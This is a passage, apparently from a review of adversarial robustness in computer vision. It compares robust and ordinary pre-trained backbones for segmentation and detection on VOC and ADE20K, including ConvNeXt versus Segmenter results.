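| Robust | 2 | 50 | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 59.0% | 28.2% |
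| Robust | 5 | 50 | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 64.8% | 35.1% |

The training recipe in the first row, two attack steps and 50 passes, is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but here it produced a network with no robustness.

The last two rows suggest that on VOC a robust backbone mainly saves training time, since an ordinary one caught up after six times as much training. For detectors, however, when Li and colleagues extended adversarial training from an ordinary backbone tenfold, robustness levelled off well below what the robust backbone achieved. On the harder ADE20K, the robust backbone was also still ahead after 128 passes, by 17.2% to 12.8% at 4/255.

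For segmentation, as for classification, it is undecided whether convolutional networks or transformers are more robust. On ADE20K, with robust pre-training, a UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T reached 17.2% mIoU at 4/255, against 14.9% for a Segmenter, a transformer with less than half as many parameters. At 8/255, the Segmenter had a slightly higher mIoU, 5.3% against 4.9%, and labelled 33.3% of pixels correctly, against 26.4% for the UPerNet. The two networks also differ in their decoders.

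There is less evidence for the finer design choices. Croce and colleagues used convolutional stems in all their ConvNeXts, because these had made the best robust classifiers, so they had no versions without them to compare. Li and colleagues likewise used ConvNeXt-T as a whole and did not test its larger kernels and fewer activations separately. Their gains show that a better robust classifier makes a better robust detector, but not which parts of the architecture are responsible.
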